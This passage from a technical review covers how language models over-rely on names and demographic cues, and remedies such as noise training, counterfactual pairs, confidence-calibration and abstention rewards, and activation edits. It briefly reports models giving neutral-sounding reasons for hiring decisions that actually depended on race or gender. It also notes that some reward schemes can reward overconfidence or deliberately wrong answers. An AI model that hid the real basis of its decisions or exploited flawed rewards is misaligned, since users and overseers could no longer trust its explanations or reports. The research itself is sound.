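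Adding contradictions also changes the base rate the model learns. Suppose that 90% of a city's buildings with "Fire Station" in their names still house a fire crew, but developers change half of these working stations into restaurants in the training data. A model given only the name would then learn a 45% probability that the building is a working fire station, which is far too low for the real city. Developers can avoid this by adding contradictions only to records with decisive evidence and keeping the natural 90% rate among records that contain only a name. This mixture follows from Bayes' rule, but none of these experiments tested it.

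### Adding noise to the names

The learned noise in the table is a compromise between showing a name and hiding it. Mensah's team replaced half of each name's representation inside the model with random numbers drawn from a range that the model learns for that name. They also penalized the model during training for keeping more information about the name than it needs. This improved five of the six scores and worsened the other by 0.7 points.

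Ghaddar and colleagues used more aggressive noise on their recognizers. For 80% of the eligible names, their method picks a wrong type at random, such as "person" for New York, and adds numbers trained to make the name look like that type. The recognizer must still label New York a place, so it has to use the context. A name is eligible only if at least three ordinary words come before or after it, so the method mostly weakens names that have some context to use instead.

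They also tried adding masked copies of sentences to the training data, and freezing the lower half of BERT so that it would keep its earlier practice at predicting hidden words. These are the results for the larger BERT model:

| Training | CoNLL test | Misleading names | Same names, expected meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.9 | 75.6 | 98.5 |
| Masked copies | 92.9 | 82.9 | 98.4 |
| Frozen lower half | 92.7 | 83.1 | 98.4 |
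| Learned noise | 92.7 | 86.1 | 98.3 |
| All three | 92.8 | 89.7 | 97.9 |

Masking helped here, probably because the researchers kept the original sentences and added masked copies only where there was enough context. Their test also used names that suggest the wrong answer, whereas the new names in the relation-extraction test were merely unfamiliar.

The losses on ordinary names were too small to be statistically significant, but ordinary names are so common that even a small loss could matter. If the combined method does lose 0.6 points on ordinary names and gain 14.1 on misleading ones, it reduces the total number of errors only when more than about 4% of names are misleading. Below that, it is worth using only if mistakes about misleading names do more harm than mistakes about ordinary ones. An older type of model, tested in other languages, lost about two points on ordinary names, and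 that loss was statistically significant.

### Training only where the cue is irrelevant

All these methods weaken the influence of names, whether or not the name matters to the question. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) separated these two cases for race and gender in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*. They built about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in a person's race or gender, and labeled each pair by whether the difference should change the answer, should not, or could reasonably do either. They trained a small Qwen3 model to treat both versions alike, using only the pairs where the difference should not change the answer.

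Their training used a reward model, a separate model that scores answers, but this model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a White or male person. The researchers therefore scored the answers being compared under the same prompt. They rewrote the answers about a man to be about a woman, scored them alongside the answers written for the woman, and penalized any difference between the two average scores. They then did the reverse.

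Ordinary training for helpfulness made the model's answers depend more on race and gender. The new method reduced this side effect and earned the highest ratings for equal treatment, with a similar gain in helpfulness. The model still treated people less equally than it had before training. When the researchers mixed in pairs where race or gender did matter, the model's answers to those were as good as before.

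The same approach could work for names, since a celebrity's name also matters to some questions and not to others.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Another approach lets the model use the name but rewards it for stating how reliable its answer is. Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as an answer based on knowledge, and there is no penalty for sounding certain.

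Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier score from that reward:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model says that a port company handles freight, and that such answers are right 70% of the time:

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
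| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 95% | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.43 |

The honest 70% earns the most. In general, if an answer has a chance p of being right and the model states confidence q,

average reward = p² − (q − p)²

The second term is zero only when q equals p. The first term grows with p, so the model also scores higher when it chooses the answer most likely to be right.

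A scoring rule is called proper if a model scores best on average by reporting its true confidence. According to *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), some published rewards for confidence lack this property. A simple penalty equal to the difference between confidence and outcome can reward overconfidence. A model that is right 70% of the time loses 0.42 on average if it states 70% confidence, but only 0.30 if it claims 100%.

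Even a proper scoring rule can fail when combined with a reward for accuracy. Damani and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score can then favor wrong answers. A model with a 50% chance of being right would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average by giving its best answer and stating 50% confidence. It could earn 0 by giving an answer certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. With the Brier score, the wrong answer still earns 0, but the best answer earns 0.25 on average.

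To test the reward, the researchers used 20,000 questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one paragraph from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model had to learn to lower its confidence when evidence was missing. They then sorted its answers into ten bands by stated confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Ordinary training produced 63.0% accuracy and a gap of 37 points, while the new reward produced 62.1% accuracy and a gap of 3 points. On six other benchmarks, the gap was 21 points with the new reward and 46 with ordinary training, so the improvement carried over only partly.

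Accuracy can fall further than this. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, repeated the method on mathematics problems with three models. Calibration improved for all three, but compared with ordinary training, accuracy was 0.6 points lower for Qwen3-8B, 2.0 lower for Qwen2.5-7B and 7.4 lower for a version of Llama. Their own method, which also asks for the model's confidence in its reasoning, reduced the drop for Llama to 2.8 points.

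Training with a confidence reward still needs examples with misleading names. If names fit 95% of the training buildings, a model that always follows the name and states 95% confidence earns an average reward of 0.90. Reading the evidence perfectly would add only 0.10. If names fit only half of the buildings, following them and stating 50% confidence earns 0.25, and reading the evidence perfectly would add 0.75.

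When developers know the right label for every example, they may not need rewards. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) recommends training a classifier directly on a proper scoring rule, which avoids the random variation from sampling answers.

### Learning when not to answer

Developers can also reward a model for declining to answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave models 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". They compared this with a version that treated "I don't know" as wrong. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B on four sets of factual questions, with and without documents from a search:

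| Training | Documents | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| "I don't know" counts as wrong | No | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% |
| "I don't know" earns 0 | No | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| None | Yes | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| "I don't know" counts as wrong | Yes | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| "I don't know" earns 0 | Yes | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, rewarding abstention lowered the share of right answers by 5.7 points and the share of wrong answers by 43 points, compared with training for accuracy alone. The untrained model gave more right answers with documents than without them, but also slightly more wrong ones.

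With these rewards, answering pays on average only when the chance of being right is above 50%. To set a different cut-off t, the penalty for a wrong answer has to be

penalty = t ÷ (1 − t)

A cut-off of 90% therefore needs a penalty of 9. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating the cut-off in the question, so that the same model can answer more readily in some settings than in others.

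In an earlier attempt to train this, the model behaved the same whatever cut-off it was given. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced this failure to a standard step in training. The usual method samples several answers to a question, subtracts the average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the spread of the rewards. If half of the answers are right and half are wrong, the right ones get +1 and the wrong ones get −1 after this step, whether the penalty for a wrong answer was 1 or 9. The model therefore never learns that a mistake with the larger penalty is worse.

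They removed the division and kept large penalties from destabilizing training. The model then responded to the cut-off. When the cut-off rose from 10% to 90%, the model went from declining about 19% of questions to declining 49%, and the accuracy of its answers rose from 68% to 81%. That is still nine points below the 90% the user asked for, so setting a target does not guarantee that the model will meet it.

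Training a model to abstain may not be necessary. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models only for accuracy and used a separate program to estimate the confidence of each answer and withhold the least confident ones. When this method answered the same share of questions as that of Wei and colleagues, its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average. The advantage in accuracy is modest, since the method did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. The practical advantage is larger, because a bank or clinic can change the confidence cut-off without retraining the model.

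Zhang and colleagues also found that changing the reward for abstaining barely changed how often the trained model abstained. By contrast, *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this reward directly controls the balance between right and wrong answers. The division step may partly explain the disagreement, since it can hide the size of any reward. With fixed rewards, a model may also settle into abstaining before it has learned the right answers, a risk described in *KARL* (2026).

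### Asking for the missing identifier

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) describes a rule for a system that looks up customers by name in a company's database. The system accepts a match if only one permitted record fits the name, asks the user to choose if several do, and stops if none does. This prevents arbitrary choices between namesakes, but a single match can still be the wrong person if the right one isn't in the database.

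If nobody is available to answer, the system can keep several possibilities open. In an example from *Time and Space* (2026), a user calls both her mother and her mother-in-law "mom". A bank transfer marked "mom living expenses" could have gone to either, so the system keeps both possibilities until it can identify the recipient from a family document or the user's answer. If it had chosen one at the start, a wrong link would have looked the same as a correct one in later searches.

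### Setting the threshold by the cost of each error

Models don't have sensible confidence cut-offs for answering by default. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B answered unless its confidence was below about 39%. That cut-off is too low if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good.

Suppose a clinic has to decide whether two records belong to one patient. On an invented scale, merging two patients' records costs 100 because one may get the other's treatment, leaving one patient's records apart costs 10, and phoning to check an address costs 1. If p is the chance that the records belong to one patient, the average costs are

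merge = 100 × (1 − p)

keep apart = 10 × p

phone = 1

Merging is cheapest above 99%, keeping the records apart is cheapest below 10%, and the clinic should phone in between. The chances below come from the earlier example of matching records by surname and date of birth:

| Surname (agrees) | Date of birth | Chance of a match | Merge | Keep apart | Phone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
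| Rare | Agrees | 99.9% | 0.1 | 10.0 | 1 | Merge |
| Common | Agrees | 90% | 10.0 | 9.0 | 1 | Phone |
| Rare | Conflicts | 0.2% | 99.8 | 0.02 | 1 | Keep apart |

If the clinic couldn't phone anyone, it should merge two records only when the probability of a match is above 91%. These cut-offs work only if the probabilities are calibrated for the records being compared. If a model assigned 99.5% to every pair with the same name, the clinic would merge them all.

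### Better evidence at the time of use

With retrieved documents, the untrained Llama model gave more right answers but no fewer wrong ones. Retrieval therefore works best with a model that can decline to answer. The query should also include more than a last name, or it may bring up another person's criminal record, as in MacIsaac's case.

A system can also require every answer to quote a fact other than the name, such as the three fire engines in the garage. A simple program can check that the quoted words appear in the record and reject "it is called a fire station" as a reason.

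But quoting a fact doesn't prove that it decided the answer. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models gave neutral-sounding reasons for hiring decisions that depended on race or gender. Developers still need to delete the quoted fact in a sample of cases and check whether the answer changes.

Stored labels need a date and a source. If 2% of businesses change their line of work each year, a label that was right when it was recorded has about a 90% chance of still being right after five years (0.98⁵). A system that needs 90% confidence should recheck any label older than that. The source shows whether two matching labels are independent or come from the same database, as may have happened with the school in Minab.

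Telling a model to ignore race and gender is less reliable. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, and all four models in their main comparison were still biased once the prompt included realistic details about the employer. They had more success editing the models' internal numbers. They averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over texts about White people, took the difference as the direction in which a model represents race, and did the same for gender. When a model read an application, they moved its numbers to the midpoint along both directions.

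This edit reduced gaps in interview rates from as much as 12 percentage points to under 2.5, and usually to under 1. It also worked when an applicant's college, rather than their name, suggested their race. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for two of the models and by 1% to 3.7% for the Gemma 3 models. But the edit removes race and gender from every decision, including medical ones where a patient's sex may matter.

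### How much information is lost without names

The main objection to these remedies is that names carry real information. Wu and colleagues tested this with their estimates of which companies would have their credit ratings downgraded. When the estimate from an original transcript was one standard deviation higher, a downgrade was 6.1 percentage points more likely. With placeholders for names, numbers, dates and places, the figure was 4.7, roughly a quarter lower. Restoring only the names of companies, people and other groups raised it to 5.8.

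GPT-4o mini could still name 67% of the companies behind the placeholders. A more thorough method that also rewrote the text reduced this to 9% and kept slightly more of the signal, at 4.9. Crude masking can therefore lose information and still leave many companies identifiable.

Context can't always replace a name either. When Mensah and colleagues tested their noise method on financial sentences with new names, it scored about 74 overall but only 54.6 on the 10% of sentences where it relied least on names.

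The objection is therefore right about methods that reduce the weight of names everywhere, such as masking names, replacing them or editing a model's internal numbers. These methods suit tasks where the name should not count at all, such as choosing whom to interview. Training a model always to follow the text is similarly limited, because it suits questions about what a document says but not questions about who someone is. Ghaddar and colleagues' method of adding noise is more selective because it needs nearby context, but it doesn't test whether that context settles the answer.

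The objection is much weaker against methods that teach a model when to trust a name. Demir and colleagues' labeled pairs do this directly for race and gender. Confidence rewards also do it if the training data includes both misleading names and records with missing evidence. The model can then still use "Fire Station" when it has no better evidence, with as much confidence as such a guess warrants.

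### The shortage of real records

The confidence and abstention experiments used trivia, mathematics and science questions. None trained a model to decide whether two customers are the same person or what a building is used for today. In Damani and colleagues' experiments, the calibration gap grew from 3 points to 21 on unfamiliar benchmarks, so a developer can't assume that a model that learned confidence from trivia will be well calibrated on customer files.

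Real records with known answers are hard to get. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes a system that searches the web for bad news about bank customers. The paper notes that labeled examples are scarce in that field, so the system's designers rely on what a language model already knows instead of training one on the task.

Official company numbers offer a partial solution. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) uses French records of companies that won public contracts, of which about 204,000 have a valid registration number. The researchers use this number to tell which records belong to the same company, and they hide it from the model. For each of 266 companies, they added two records from other companies with very similar names. In 97 of these 532 cases, the displayed name was identical to one of the original company's names. They built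 the data as a test, but developers could train on pairs made the same way.

Most countries don't publish registration numbers for private individuals. A registration number also doesn't show what a company does now or what a building is now used for. To train a model on fire stations that have become restaurants, someone would have to visit the buildings or look at recent photographs.
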